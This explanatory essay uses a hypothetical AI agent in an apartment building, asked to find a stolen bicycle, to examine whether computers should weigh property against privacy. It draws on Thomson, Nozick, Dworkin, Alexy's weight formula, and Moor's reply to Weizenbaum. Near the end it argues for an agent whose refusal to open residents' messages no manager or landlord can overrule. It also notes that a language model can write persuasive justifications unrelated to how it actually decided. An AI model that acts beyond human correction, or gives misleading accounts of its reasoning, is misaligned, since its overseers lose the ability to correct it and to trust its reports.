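# Should Computers Make Moral Judgements Between Competing Rights?

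## What it means for a computer to weigh property against privacy

A moral judgement is a conclusion about what someone ought to do when people's interests or rights are at stake. Some of these judgements require weighing one person's right against another's. For example, catching a thief may require watching people who stole nothing. People used to make nearly all such choices, but computers now make some of them, because companies and households give them access to cameras, door locks and messages, with instructions to act on what they find. Philosophers have argued since at least the 1970s about which decisions, if any, should be kept from computers.

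Suppose an apartment building uses an AI agent, a program that can operate other software on its own, to manage the doors and carry the messages that residents send one another through the building's app. The agent is built on a language model, a system that is trained on text and answers questions. A resident, Ana, finds her bicycle missing from the locked basement and asks the agent to find out who took it.

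The agent can search the building's door-entry log and private messages, though nobody there except the thief has done anything wrong. The log lists which key fob opened which door, and when, so it would show who went down to the basement overnight, but also who came home at four in the morning. The messages might include an offer to sell a bicycle or an admission to a friend, but they certainly mention illnesses, debts and quarrels unrelated to the theft.

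### What Ana and her neighbours have a right to

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rights* (2005) defines a right, roughly, as an entitlement to do something or be in some state, or an entitlement that others act or refrain from acting in some way. It then divides rights into components, following the American legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld. The most important component here is the claim. Ana has a claim that her neighbours leave her bicycle alone if and only if they have a duty to her to leave it alone. Owning the bicycle also means that she may ride it, that she can lend, sell or abandon it, and that nobody else can do those things on her behalf.

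The neighbours' rights over their messages have a similar structure. Each neighbour has a claim against outsiders reading what they wrote, and can waive it by handing the messages over. If every neighbour did so, Ana's request would raise no difficulty.

Both sides can point to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Article 17, as printed in the United Nations' *The International Bill of Human Rights* (2026), gives everyone the right to own property and forbids taking it arbitrarily. Article 12 covers private life, and Utrecht University's *Article 12* points out that covering family life, the home and correspondence as well was new. Any sensible reading of "correspondence" includes messages in an app.

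The nature of the right to privacy is less settled. The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson began *The right to privacy* (1975) by remarking that nobody seems to have a very clear idea what it is. Thomson argued that it is a cluster of property rights and rights over one's person. Most theorists accept a moral right to privacy, according to *The right to privacy unveiled*, but they disagree about its nature, and perhaps the largest group of Thomson's opponents treat it as a right of control. If Thomson is correct, Ana's case is partly a conflict between property rights, though that would not make the agent's problem any easier.

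Thomson also draws a more helpful distinction, between rights in the cluster that limit how others may acquire private information and rights that govern how they may use it, as Pomona College's *Doubts About the Right to Privacy* explains. The building already holds the door log because it needs one to run the doors, so searching the log for a thief is mainly a question of use. Opening the messages would mean acquiring new private information, and much more of it.

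### Conflict, override and what remains afterwards

Two rights conflict in a case when nobody can fully protect one without setting back the other. Strictly speaking, Ana's claim that people leave her bicycle alone does not conflict with her neighbours' claim that people leave their messages alone, because everyone could respect both by doing nothing. The conflict begins once the thief has violated Ana's claim and somebody tries to enforce it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a related observation by Holmes and Sunstein that, when the state enforces rights, even a right to be left alone requires someone to provide a service. In Ana's building, providing that service would reduce the neighbours' privacy.

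One right overrides another when acting on the first is justified even though it sets back the second. Thomson's *Some Ruminations on Rights* (1977) gives the example of a child who will die without a certain drug. The only supply within reach is yours, in a locked box on your back porch, and nobody can ask you because you are out of town. Thomson held that a rescuer may break the box open. Doing so infringes your right that nobody break it, but would violate that right only if breaking the box were also wrong. Here it is not wrong, because the threat to the child's life overrides your property rights.

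The same threat would not justify killing you to save the child. Your right not to be killed is, in Thomson's word, more "stringent" than your right to the box. But Thomson doubted that every right has a fixed stringency, and thought it might vary with the holder's circumstances. Suppose the rescuers telephone for permission and you refuse. Whether they should go ahead anyway seems to depend largely on what the thing means to you. Destroying the last photograph of your dead mother to save a life seems harder to justify than snapping your toothpick.

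Ana's case reverses the example, since privacy may now have to yield to property, and no child's life is at stake. Searching one night's log might well be justified, in which case the agent would infringe the neighbours' privacy without violating it. Reading everybody's messages to recover an ordinary bicycle looks like a violation. If the stringency of a right varies, as Thomson suspected, no general ranking of privacy and property could tell the agent what to do, because losing a bicycle someone needs for their job is different from losing a spare one.

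Thomson's evidence that an overridden right still exists is that the rescuers must afterwards offer to pay at least part of the cost of the box and the drug. It is hard to see why they would owe you anything if you had no right against them. By the same reasoning, the neighbours could expect something after a justified search, perhaps to be told that it happened and to have the results deleted.

A rival school, the specificationists, would say that the neighbours had no right against this particular search. They think each right has its exceptions built in, so rights never truly conflict. The standard example is Joel Feinberg's hiker, who survives a blizzard by breaking into an empty cabin. Shafer-Landau (1995) sets out the specificationist inference that if the hiker was permitted to enter, the owner's right must have contained an exception for emergencies. Feinberg and Thomson objected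 that nobody could write out all the exceptions to even one right. They also objected that a right defined this way can't help decide who should prevail, because we know what the right covers only after deciding that. The first objection is the practical one for a machine, because it cannot consult a list that nobody can finish. Someone still has to work out whether a stolen bicycle counts as an exception, which requires the same comparison of Ana's loss with her neighbours'.

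The argument from payment has weakened somewhat. Spafford (2025), in *Rights Infringement, Compensation, and Luck Egalitarianism*, rejects the principle that whoever infringes a right must compensate its holder. In one of Spafford's cases, a computer glitch sends an email that appears to give the recipient permission to do something. The recipient has no reason to doubt the email, acts on it, and causes the supposed sender a serious loss. The recipient has wronged the sender, but Spafford argues that the principle should be rejected because it seems unfair to make a blameless person bear the whole loss. Thomson's later work made an exception for blameless infringements, and Spafford acknowledges that the argument does not apply to that version. The case also differs greatly from opening people's mail on purpose, since the recipient reasonably believed the sender had given permission.

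### Advising, applying a rule and settling the priority

What the agent actually does about the bicycle depends on the role that people have given it.

In an advisory role, the agent makes a recommendation and a human decides. The agent tells the building's manager that the log will probably narrow the search to a few people, and that reading the messages would expose far more private information than useful evidence. It recommends searching only the log. The manager then makes the final decision, which takes effect without anyone else's approval. Researchers are building prototypes of such systems, called artificial moral advisors. The University of Kent's *People's trust in AI systems to make moral decisions* describes them as AI systems that help people make moral decisions based on established ethical theories, principles or guidelines.

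Now suppose that the residents voted last year to let the agent search the log for the night of a reported theft, but open messages only with the consent of the people who wrote them. When Ana reports the theft, the agent searches that night's log without asking anyone's permission and leaves the messages closed. *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (Nyilasy, Hito and colleagues, 2026) calls this moral compliance, which means upholding moral rules "for decisions somebody else has already made". The paper's example is a clothing company that has signed up to standards against forced labour. An AI system that screens the company's suppliers enforces a rule that people have already agreed on, and does not decide for itself whether forced labour is wrong.

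Without the rule, the agent has to make a moral decision. It has Ana's request, access to everything, and no instruction about what counts for more, so to act at all, even to refuse, it must decide how far her neighbours' privacy gives way to her property. Nyilasy and colleagues made the same distinction in their fifth study. Half the participants read that the company had already committed to outside labour standards and needed someone to apply them, while the rest read that it had no standards yet and needed someone to define them.

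These roles differ in how much moral reasoning the agent does and in how much power it has to act, so they can't be ranked on a single scale of machine power. An advising agent may do all of the moral reasoning but be unable to act on it. The agent with the residents' rule opens the log entirely by itself, without having to decide whether theft matters more than privacy.

The boundaries between these roles are also unclear. Suppose the log points to Ana's former partner, who paid for half the bicycle. If the rule doesn't cover whether this counts as theft, the agent must either stop and ask or decide for itself, and if it decides, it is no longer just complying. Similarly, an agent meant only to advise is in effect deciding when a busy manager approves every recommendation unread, even though the manager formally makes the final call.

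### The ability to decide and the power to decide

An old objection holds that talk of computers weighing rights is confused, because computers do not decide anything and people only use them to make decisions. *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?* (Moor, 1979) still offers a good reply.

Moor first separated two senses of making a decision. In the narrow sense it means only arriving at a choice, as when someone picks a card during a trick, and flipping a coin is enough. In the broad sense it means finding the options, evaluating them and selecting one on that basis. Moor argued that computers could already make decisions in the broad sense, and gave the example of Arthur Samuel's checkers program, which looked a few moves ahead, scored the resulting positions and adjusted its scoring as it played more games. It became good enough to beat a human champion. Moor also didn't think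 a decision has to be conscious, since drivers make complicated choices in heavy traffic while thinking about something else.

The remaining objection is that the human user really makes the decision. Moor answered that this confuses the ability to make decisions with the power to make them. Ability is a matter of skill, while power comes from having the right position and authority. Many people may be able to make the decisions of a United States president, but only one person at a time has the power to do so, and that power comes from an election under the Constitution. Voters use the president to make decisions, but the president still makes them. People can give a computer decision-making power in the same way, and Moor wrote that "to delegate decision making power is to delegate control."

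In Ana's building, the agent gains the power to decide between privacy and property when the manager gives it access to the message archive and permission to use it without being asked. It may be able to weigh the two rights very well before then, but it decides nothing for anyone. An agent can also have this power and use it badly. A crude script that opened every mailbox whenever someone reported a theft would have the power to decide but hardly any ability to weigh the rights involved.

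The reply shows only that a computer can be a decision maker in the sense that matters to the people affected, whose messages are open or closed depending on what it selects. Ana's neighbours would have the same complaint whether or not the agent was making a moral judgement. The reply does not show that the computer understands privacy, or that anyone could fairly blame it. Moor, for one, thought that computers bear no moral or legal responsibility for what they decide. Someone who believes that moral judgement requires understanding can accept everything Moor said about checkers and still deny that the agent judges.

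### Four questions that people run together

Moor also separated two questions about any computer that makes decisions: how competent it is, and why, given our values, using it would be better than using a person. Moor would never let computers choose our basic values or their order of priority. Ana's case requires dividing the questions further, because people who argue about machine judgement often answer one question with evidence that is relevant to another.

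Tests of AI models bear most directly on whether machines can judge such cases well, but they run into a difficulty that Moor described. Some decisions have clear standards. A bet on a horse wins or loses, so a record of wins is enough to prove skill. Others, such as a professor's grading of essays, have fuzzy standards, and an assessor also has to look at the reasons behind them. Ana's request involves both kinds of decision. It is clear what would count as naming the right thief, but not whether the agent should have read the messages to do so. A long list of recovered bicycles would not be evidence that reading them was right.

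Opinion surveys and experiments can show whether people want machines to make these judgements. Hüholt (2026) found that people facing a moral decision were more willing to delegate it to an AI system than to another human being, although earlier research had generally found an aversion to using AI in moral matters. Such a result shows what people choose in a given setting, but their choice may be unwise.

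Deciding whether people *should* want a computer to weigh these rights takes philosophical argument, with the findings about competence and public attitudes as some of its premises. Suppose the agent has an excellent record, and all but two residents of a building vote to let it read messages after a theft. The vote is strong evidence that the arrangement would be popular, but it does not waive the two dissenters' claims, because only the holder of a claim can waive it. An argument that the majority may override those claims needs another basis, such as the harm that thefts do in the building.

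What the law should allow is another question, and the main evidence on it comes from court cases and the record of policy. The law can rightly permit some things that are morally wrong, and it may have good reason to forbid an act that would be right in a single case, because a legal rule has to work in every building, including those where the manager pries. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* warns that policy does not simply put ethical theory into practice, because the powerful resist rules that restrict them. A statute that lets landlords search tenants' messages may therefore reflect only the landlords' influence over the legislature.

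## Whether a balance between two rights can be calculated

The agent in Ana's building could not decide what to do from a fixed ranking of privacy and property, but it might be able to with a procedure that considers the facts of each theft. Lawyers have written such procedures, including a formula simple enough to work out on a pocket calculator. Several philosophers think any such procedure is a mistake, because people's rights are not quantities to trade against one another.

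### Three accounts of conflicting rights

Robert Nozick, an American libertarian philosopher, objected to this kind of balancing in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He used the term "utilitarianism of rights" for a theory that seeks to minimize the total number of rights violations. Under this theory, it could be right to punish an innocent person to calm a mob rampaging through a town. Nozick thought that rights should instead work as side constraints, which limit what anyone may do in pursuit of any goal, including preventing other people from violating rights. He argued that "no moral balancing act can take place among us" because people lead separate lives, and a person sacrificed for a larger total gets nothing in return.

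A machine that followed Nozick would be easy to program, at least in outline. It would rule out every action that violates a constraint, then choose the remaining action that best served its goal. If one constraint were "do not read private messages", the agent would not read them, no matter how many bicycles disappeared. Its refusal would not violate Ana's rights, because Nozick held that failing to protect a right is different from violating it. Ana would be entitled to the agent's help only through some special arrangement, such as a clause in her lease.

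Writing the list of constraints is the hard part. Nozick's constraints deal mainly with physical aggression, so somebody would have to decide whether searching a door log belongs on the same list as assault. Nozick also left open whether a catastrophe could justify breaking a constraint. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* explains that he is looser still in a later chapter of the book, where he allows some crossings of people's boundaries without their consent if they receive due compensation. On that version, the agent might search the log and pay the neighbours. But it is hard to imagine what it could pay a neighbour whose illness it had revealed to the landlord, and Nozick requires consent where compensation is impossible or very difficult.

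The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin is known for comparing rights to trump cards. In *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), he defines a right as something that counts in favour of a political decision protecting a person's enjoyment of it, even when the decision serves no other political aim and sets some back. A community pursuing a collective goal, by contrast, may give a person less simply because that produces more overall. For the agent, such overall gains would lose their usual force as reasons, so it could not open the messages merely because the building would then have fewer thefts and cheaper insurance.

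But Ana also holds a trump, and the metaphor doesn't cover conflicts between two trumps. Dworkin rejected balancing and thought the issue was "the very different question of what morality requires." That may be correct, but it gives a programmer very little to put into code. An agent that followed Dworkin's approach would have to work out why privacy and property matter and which has the better claim to protection here, so it would be making a full moral decision.

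Jeremy Waldron, another legal philosopher, treats conflicts as an ordinary result of how rights work. In Waldron's *Rights and human rights*, one right creates several "waves of duties." The right not to suffer torture gives officials a duty not to torture, and gives other people duties to investigate allegations and train the police. Two rights conflict when it is impossible to perform all the duties they create.

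Separating the duties that a right creates is useful to a machine. Ana's right gives her neighbours a duty not to take the bicycle, and perhaps gives the building's manager duties to keep the basement locked and to look into thefts. Only the duty to look into thefts conflicts with privacy, and only partly, since the agent can report the theft, ask for witnesses and have the lock checked without reading anything. The agent would first do everything compatible with both rights, which leaves a smaller conflict to settle.

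In a 1989 article, Waldron added that some conflicts need no weighing because what the claimant wants is at odds with the right they invoke, as when Nazis demand free speech. A thief who claims privacy for a message advertising Ana's bicycle is perhaps in a similar position, but the agent would have to open everybody's messages to find it.

### The four steps of the proportionality test

Courts in many countries apply the proportionality test, a step-by-step check on any measure that limits a right. *Mining Legal Arguments in Court Decisions* (2022) sets out the steps, largely following the Israeli judge Aharon Barak, and uses them to label the arguments in European human rights judgments.

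The measure must first have a legitimate purpose. Recovering stolen property would pass, while finding out which tenants have overnight guests would not. Second, the measure must be suitable, meaning that it helps achieve the purpose. If the thief climbed in through a window, searching the door log would not help, so the search fails this step. Third, the measure must be necessary, meaning that no less intrusive means would work as well. If the door log is enough to identify the thief, reading the messages fails this step, and no one has to decide how much privacy is worth. Finally, the measure must be proportionate in the strict sense, meaning that its benefit stands in a proper relation to the harm it does to the right.

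Courts don't always separate the steps. The European Convention on Human Rights does not strictly distinguish necessity from strict proportionality. South Africa's constitution, which *The Practice of Integrity* quotes, lists factors including the nature of the right, the extent of the limitation and whether less restrictive means exist.

In *The Construction of Constitutional Rights*, the German legal theorist Robert Alexy (2012) explains why the last step, strict proportionality, is the difficult one. Suitability and necessity concern avoidable losses, where a different measure would spare one right without harming the other. Strict proportionality is used to decide who loses when somebody must. An agent could therefore do much of the test without any view on whether privacy matters more than property. It would need to know which doors the log covers and whether the thief used one of them.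 Someone must still judge which of two searches is less intrusive, but that is easy when comparing one night's log with everyone's messages.

### The weight formula and the bicycle

Alexy's proposal for the final step is a formula, which Alexy (2003), in *On Balancing and Subsumption*, gives in full. With property as right 1 and privacy as right 2, it reads:

W = (I₁ · W₁ · R₁) / (I₂ · W₂ · R₂)

I is the intensity of interference, meaning how badly the right would suffer in this case. Alexy grades it as light (1), moderate (2) or serious (4). Here it measures how much the search would harm the neighbours' privacy, and how much property Ana would lose if the agent did not search. W₁ and W₂ are abstract weights, meaning how much each right matters apart from any particular case, graded on the same scale. For example, Alexy gives the right to life a higher abstract weight than the general freedom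 to do as one likes. When two rights have equal abstract weights, as many do, W₁ and W₂ cancel out.

R is the reliability of the factual premises on each side. It is 1 if they are certain or reliable, ½ if they are plausible and ¼ if they are merely not evidently false. A result above 1 means that property overrides privacy, and a result below 1 means that privacy prevails. (Alexy puts the right that the measure would infringe on top. That turns each of the figures below upside down and leaves the verdicts alone.)

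Suppose Ana's loss is moderate and both rights have an abstract weight of 2. Reading everyone's messages is certain to be a serious interference, but it is only plausible that the messages would reveal the thief. Searching one night's log is a light interference and will reliably show which fobs opened the basement door.

| Search | Property (I · W · R) | Privacy (I · W · R) | Result | Which right prevails |
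|---|---|---|---|---|
| Messages | 2 · 2 · ½ | 4 · 2 · 1 | 0.25 | Privacy |
| Log, graded light | 2 · 2 · 1 | 1 · 2 · 1 | 2 | Property |
| Log, graded moderate | 2 · 2 · 1 | 2 · 2 · 1 | 1 | Neither |
| Log, graded serious | 2 · 2 · 1 | 4 · 2 · 1 | 0.5 | Privacy |

The verdict on the messages is hard to change. Even if Ana needs the bicycle for her job, so that her loss is serious, the result rises only to 0.5. A tie would also require certainty that the messages name the thief. The verdict on the log is easier to change, because one change of grade produces a tie and a second reverses the verdict. Less reliable evidence would also produce a tie. If residents often hold the basement door for one another, the log is only plausible evidence, and the result drops to 1 with privacy still graded light.

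The multiplication is easy, but classifying the log search as a light interference takes moral judgement, and a resident hiding from a violent former partner would classify it differently. The formula also has no variable for the number of people affected. If forty neighbours each suffer a light interference, somebody has to decide whether that adds up to a serious one, and Nozick, for one, would object to the adding. Alexy himself wrote that the formula's real premises are judgements and that the numbers only illustrate how they fit together. Fábio Peixoto objects in *Robert Alexy's balancing* that the method leaves judges the power to assign the weights, which is the power it was supposed to discipline.

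Even the choice of numbers for the grades can change the result. If the grades are 1, 2 and 4, a serious loss on merely plausible evidence ties with a certain, moderate one, since 4 · ½ = 2. If they are 1, 2 and 3, the serious loss scores only 1.5 and the moderate one outweighs it. Alexy prefers the doubling sequence because it reflects the idea that a right's resistance grows faster than the interference does, which is a sensible reason but a moral one. On a finer scale of nine grades, life imprisonment for dropping a cigar stub scores 256 against the state with doubling, but only 8 if the grades are numbered from 1 to 9 and subtracted.

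When the two rights weigh the same, someone must still decide which side wins. Alexy discusses a German case about *Titanic*, a satirical magazine that called a paraplegic reserve officer a "born murderer" and later a "cripple". The Federal Constitutional Court regarded the damages award as a serious interference with free expression. It thought the first insult, given the satirical context, was a moderate or even light breach of the officer's rights, so on Alexy's reconstruction expression won by 4/2. The second insult was a serious breach, which made the ratio 4/4, and the magazine had to pay. The tie therefore went to the side that wanted to limit free expression. *Limited Review in Balancing Fundamental Rights* notes that the usual definition of proportionality gives public authorities this benefit of the doubt, but that who should get it is a substantive question that the structure of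 balancing does not answer. An elected legislature has some claim to it, but a building's software has no obvious claim, so the residents would have to choose a default.

The formula is good for working out a grade that nobody has stated. Alexy works backwards from a judgment that upheld Germany's ban on cannabis. The court had called the legislature's factual assumptions no better than plausible, which gives the public health side a factor of ½. Even if the danger to health was serious, that side comes to 4 · ½ = 2, so the court must have regarded the ban as at most a moderate interference with liberty. The same method would work on the agent. If it opens everyone's mail on a suspicion that is no better than plausible, and the two rights have equal abstract weight, it is treating the exposure of that mail as a moderate interference at most, whatever explanation it prints.

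### Where the grades come from

Designers have at least four ways to supply the judgements, and they put the moral work in different hands.

The oldest approach is to write the rules by hand. *Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights* (2025) distinguishes case-by-case balancing from "definitional balancing", in which a constitutional court settles a conflict in general terms so that others can predict later outcomes. The residents' rule from last year, which opens the log after a theft and keeps the messages closed, is a small example of definitional balancing. The residents did the grading once, in a meeting, and the agent only has to comply. Anyone can read the rule and object to it. The rule also constrains the agent more than a formula would. *Balancing, Subsumption, and the Constraining Role of Legal Text* accepts that balancing can be perfectly rational,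 but distinguishes rationality from external constraint. The drawback is that a rule written for bicycle thefts by strangers fits badly when the suspect paid for half of the bicycle.

People who write such rules can draw on existing proposals for grading harm. *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* (2024) proposes assessing the likelihood and severity of harm to each right separately, with severity drawn from case law, and only then asking which interest prevails. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) introduces balancing earlier, because it interprets the word "combination" in the Act's definition of risk, a combination of the probability and severity of harm, as a balancing analysis. The 2024 order seems safer for a machine because a strong case for Ana can't lower the grade given to her neighbours' loss. Both methods still depend on someone's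 earlier judgement about what is severe.

A program can also learn a principle from experts' verdicts. Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, built MedEthEx in the 2000s as a prototype adviser for cases in which a patient refuses treatment. The program received each case as numbers from −2 to +2, which recorded how far each option satisfied or violated the duties to do good, to avoid harm and to respect the patient's autonomy. It worked out a rule from ethicists' verdicts on sample cases: a refusal should be challenged if it is not fully autonomous and accepting it would either cause harm or badly neglect the patient's good. This was an achievement, since the ethicists had not stated the rule themselves. The program learned how to weigh the numbers against each other, but people still had to enter them. A version for Ana's building could learn from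 experts that a light intrusion is acceptable when the loss at stake is moderate, but someone would still have to tell it that the log search is a light intrusion.

The third design replaces experts with a crowd. Noothigattu and colleagues, in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017), used answers from 1.3 million people on the Moral Machine, a website where visitors choose whom a self-driving car should spare in a crash. *Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems* (2022) describes the method as training a model of people's preferences and, when a new dilemma arises, applying a voting rule to the preferences it predicts. The system needs only to predict which option each person would pick, so nobody grades anything. If a neighbour asks why the decision went against her privacy, the only explanation available is that most people would probably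 have chosen the same.

*Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) presents rules meant to treat minorities better. Under these rules, a fifth of the voters, if they agree among themselves, should get their way in about a fifth of the decisions over a long run. That seems fair for choosing where to hold the office lunch, but getting their way once in five decisions is little comfort to someone whose letters the agent opened the other four times. The paper warns that its results don't show that such models can automate moral reasoning.

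When a trained language model does the weighing, the grades can come from its training. *Towards a New Grammar of Reasoning for Artificial Legal Intelligence* (2026) proposes a legal reasoning system inspired by the Mecelle, the Ottoman civil code. The paper cites Alexy's formula for the idea that each case needs a fresh balance, then bases part of the weighting on what it calls "semantic resonance derived from model training." Such a system could handle the half-owned bicycle and give a fluent reason for grading the log search as light, but no person would have entered that grade, voted on it or seen it beforehand. Researchers have begun to measure how consistently language models grade such cases.

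For a building with one door log, writing the rule by hand seems the best way to start, because the residents can see the grade and change it. The argument for a learned system gets stronger as the cases become more varied and the rule more often fails to cover them.

### Whether the two rights share a scale

All of this assumes that a lost bicycle can be weighed against a neighbour's exposed secrets. Joseph Raz, a legal philosopher, argued in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that some valuable things are incommensurable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good. A sign of this is that slightly improving one option doesn't settle the choice. Someone torn between becoming a lawyer and becoming a clarinettist will usually still be torn if the law firm offers slightly more money. If the two careers had been exactly equal, the extra money should have decided it. Stavros Tsakyrakis,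 a Greek constitutional lawyer, made a related criticism of the proportionality test in 2009. He thought that talk of weights gives human rights cases a false precision, and that courts should argue openly about the moral issues instead.

Apples can be compared with oranges by weighing them or pricing them by the pound, as the American law professor Alexander Aleinikoff observed. The crudest form of the objection, that nobody can compare the two, is therefore wrong, and *On Apples and Oranges* (2013) defends Aleinikoff against the charge of having made it. He thought the real problem was where judges get their scale, which had to come from something outside their personal preferences.

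Alexy answers that a court compares how important each loss is from the point of view of the constitution, and that a rough scale such as light, moderate and serious is enough to make the losses commensurable. People who argue about what the constitution requires already assume a shared standpoint from which one of them could be wrong. The German critics Jürgen Habermas and Bernhard Schlink called balancing arbitrary or subjective. Alexy replied that judges give reasons for their grades and that a claim can be contestable without being irrational.

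This is a fairly good answer to the charge that balancing is irrational. It is a weaker answer to Tsakyrakis, who could agree that the court reasoned sensibly about the word "cripple" and still say that it decided the case by reasoning about humiliation and added the weights afterwards. Ana's building also has no constitution. Its nearest equivalents are the law of the country, the leases and whatever the residents have agreed, and these may not provide much of a common standpoint on the value of a bicycle.

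The philosopher Ruth Chang offers a different reply, which does not need a common unit. Chang argues that very unequal cases show that different values are comparable. Mozart and Michelangelo worked in different arts, but each was plainly more creative than a hopeless practitioner of the other's art. Similarly, losing one's home to a fraudster is worse than having someone glance at one line of a door log, and exposing forty people's medical histories is worse than losing a bicycle bell. Chang describes the options in some cases between these extremes as "on a par". They are comparable, but neither is better and they are not exactly equal, so a small improvement to one does not settle the choice.

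If Chang is right, Alexy's rough scale has an unexpected advantage. Suppose that the log search ties with Ana's loss, and we then learn that the bicycle also had a new bell. Her loss is still moderate, so the tie remains, as it should if the two options are on a par. A system that scored her loss at 0.512 and her neighbours' at 0.513 would favour privacy, and the bell could be enough to reverse the result. Alexy rules out continuous scales between 0 and 1 because nobody could justify such fine distinctions. Engineers should take this objection seriously, because learned systems easily produce such scores. With the rough scale, a trivial detail can still change the result in a case near the border between two grades, but the people affected can at least see where the border is and argue about it.

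Almost none of this is an argument against machines in particular. A human manager who weighs the log against the bicycle has no common unit either, and if Nozick is right that nobody may balance one person's rights against another's, neither the manager nor the agent may do it. Kai Moller (2007), in *Balancing and the structure of constitutional rights*, observes that many philosophers reject balancing for moral rights, although constitutional courts around the world practise it, and concludes that Alexy fails to show that balancing has a rightful place even in those courts. Anyone persuaded by that conclusion should want human judges to stop balancing too.

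People and computer agents differ here only when the reasons don't settle the matter. Chang thinks that when options are on a par, people can choose by committing themselves to one. Ana and her neighbours could decide to put up with some theft in their building to keep their comings and goings private, and the residents of another building could reasonably decide the opposite. An agent breaks the same tie through a default that somebody set or an accident of its training, and in neither case have the residents chosen. Its designers can at least have it recognise a result of 1, keep the log closed for now and ask the residents.

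## Whether a machine's good decisions would be enough

Suppose the agent in Ana's building gets every case right: it searches the log when it should, leaves the messages closed when it should, and asks the residents when the reasons don't settle the matter. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, would still have objected to it. In the 1960s he wrote ELIZA, a chatbot that imitated a psychotherapist, mostly by turning people's words into questions, and he was alarmed when people confided in it. In a 1976 book he accepted that computers can make judicial decisions and psychiatric judgements, and that some of these may be correct, but he thought people ought not to give computers such tasks. In a passage that *The Limits of Computation* quotes, he wrote that computers reach their decisions "always and necessarily on bases no human being should be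 willing to accept."

Weizenbaum's objection would hold even if a machine made good decisions. Just Tech's *Computer Power and Human Reason*, an entry on his book, stresses his distinction between deciding and choosing. Deciding is computation, which can ultimately be programmed, while choosing comes from judgement, which includes emotions and other factors that can't be quantified. On this view, an agent using Alexy's formula would decide between privacy and property without choosing between them. Weizenbaum also thought that a computer's intelligence must always be alien to real human concerns. By that reasoning, an agent that has never owned a bicycle or hidden an illness should not weigh property against privacy.

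### What makes a basis acceptable

Moor answered Weizenbaum in the same 1979 paper in which he separated the ability to decide from the power to decide. He thought that objecting to a computer as an outsider confused a lack of information with a lack of competence. A visiting doctor may treat a remote community's illnesses better than anyone who lives there, and a computer may be good at choosing antibiotics even though it never catches an infection.

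Moor also complained that Weizenbaum never made clear what "bases" meant. If the word meant a computer's internal workings, he argued, we constantly judge other people competent without inspecting theirs, and a computer that outperformed people would very likely work differently from them. If it meant the justifications a computer can offer, anyone could examine those and judge whether they were good. Moor could imagine a computer supporting its rulings with detailed precedents or even a superb theory of justice. He admitted that this might never happen, but thought that only evidence could show whether it would.

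His example of such evidence was MYCIN, a program that advised doctors on treating bacterial infections. Doctors answered its questions about laboratory results, allergies and the site of the infection, and the program applied more than 200 rules, each linking a set of conditions to a conclusion. Doctors often have to start treatment before anyone has identified the bacteria, and experts disagree about some therapies, so nobody could mark all its advice right or wrong. But a doctor could ask MYCIN why it needed a piece of information or how it had reached a conclusion. In a preliminary evaluation, experts found 75% of its recommendations acceptable.

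The manager of Ana's building could check the agent in a similar way, by testing each statement in its explanation and rejecting the decision if one is false. MYCIN had an advantage over a language model because the rules that produced its advice also produced its explanations. A language model can write a persuasive justification for a decision it reached in some other way. In that case, the manager would learn whether this decision is defensible, but little about how the agent will decide next time.

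Moor's reply shows that Weizenbaum's words "always and necessarily" were too strong, but it does less to undermine the rest of his position. In a longer version of the passage, which *Judging Computation* quotes, Weizenbaum called the relevant issues ethical rather than technological or mathematical. Moor himself allowed that there may be good reasons to deny an outsider the power to make some decisions, however competent the outsider is. He also warned against accepting "the computer says so" as a justification. A company might announce that a computer had decided to lay off a fifth of the staff, when the computer had only worked out which fifth had the least seniority.

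### Three limits that Moor rejected

Even if a computer proves competent, people still have to ask whether their values favour using it. Moor considered three general limits, which he called dubious maxims, and found a counterexample to each.

One maxim is that computers should never make decisions that people want to make. People enjoy making their own choices, and a computer that told you which shoe to put on first each morning would make your life worse, however well it chose. But people may also want to make some medical decisions themselves, and Moor saw a powerful moral argument for letting a computer make those if its diagnoses and treatments would save many more lives.

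Another is that computers should never make decisions that people can make more competently. Moor's counterexamples were some kinds of factory work and long space voyages, which may be so boring or dangerous that it's worth accepting somewhat worse decisions to spare people from them. In Ana's building, a night porter could probably judge better than the agent which visitors to let in at 3 a.m., but the residents may think nobody should have to sit in the lobby all night to do it.

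The maxim Moor found most reasonable is that computers should never make decisions that people cannot overrule. As a counterexample, he imagined that human drivers kill tens of thousands of people and injure hundreds of thousands, that computers drive much more safely, and that accidents rise sharply whenever people overrule the computers. He thought there would then be a persuasive moral and prudential argument for making it practically impossible to overrule them.

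The driving example is convincing largely because anyone can count crashes. Nobody could compile comparable statistics for Ana's building. If the manager stops a search that the agent has begun, fewer thieves may be caught, but whether stopping it was a mistake depends on how much the neighbours' privacy mattered, which is the question in dispute. The example therefore does little to justify a search that no human can stop.

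A *refusal* that no human can overrule is easier to defend. The manager may be nosy, or the landlord may want an excuse to evict somebody, so the residents could reasonably want an agent that keeps their messages closed even if either of them orders it to open them. If the refusal turns out to be wrong, Ana loses a bicycle, which can usually be replaced, whereas a landlord who has read a message can't be made to forget it.

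### The exception for basic values

Moor concluded that people should treat computer decision-making as an instrument and use it wherever it serves their values and goals better than the alternative. This approach needs some values to start from, so he made one exception, which was that computers should never decide people's basic values or the order of priority among them. Basic values are the ultimate standard for judging other decisions, so by definition there is no further standard for judging them. As examples of what could go wrong, Moor gave a computer that promoted computer welfare at the expense of human welfare and one that treated inconsistency as the mark of good reasoning.

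Moor's list of basic values includes human life and happiness, the reduction of suffering, and the search for truth, but not property or privacy. If those two are only means to happiness, a competent computer might be allowed to work out which one serves it better. But many people would object to a stranger reading their letters even if they would never find out and nothing would come of it, which suggests that privacy is more than a means. If both values are basic, an agent that declared privacy more important than property, for everyone and in every case, would clearly break Moor's rule.

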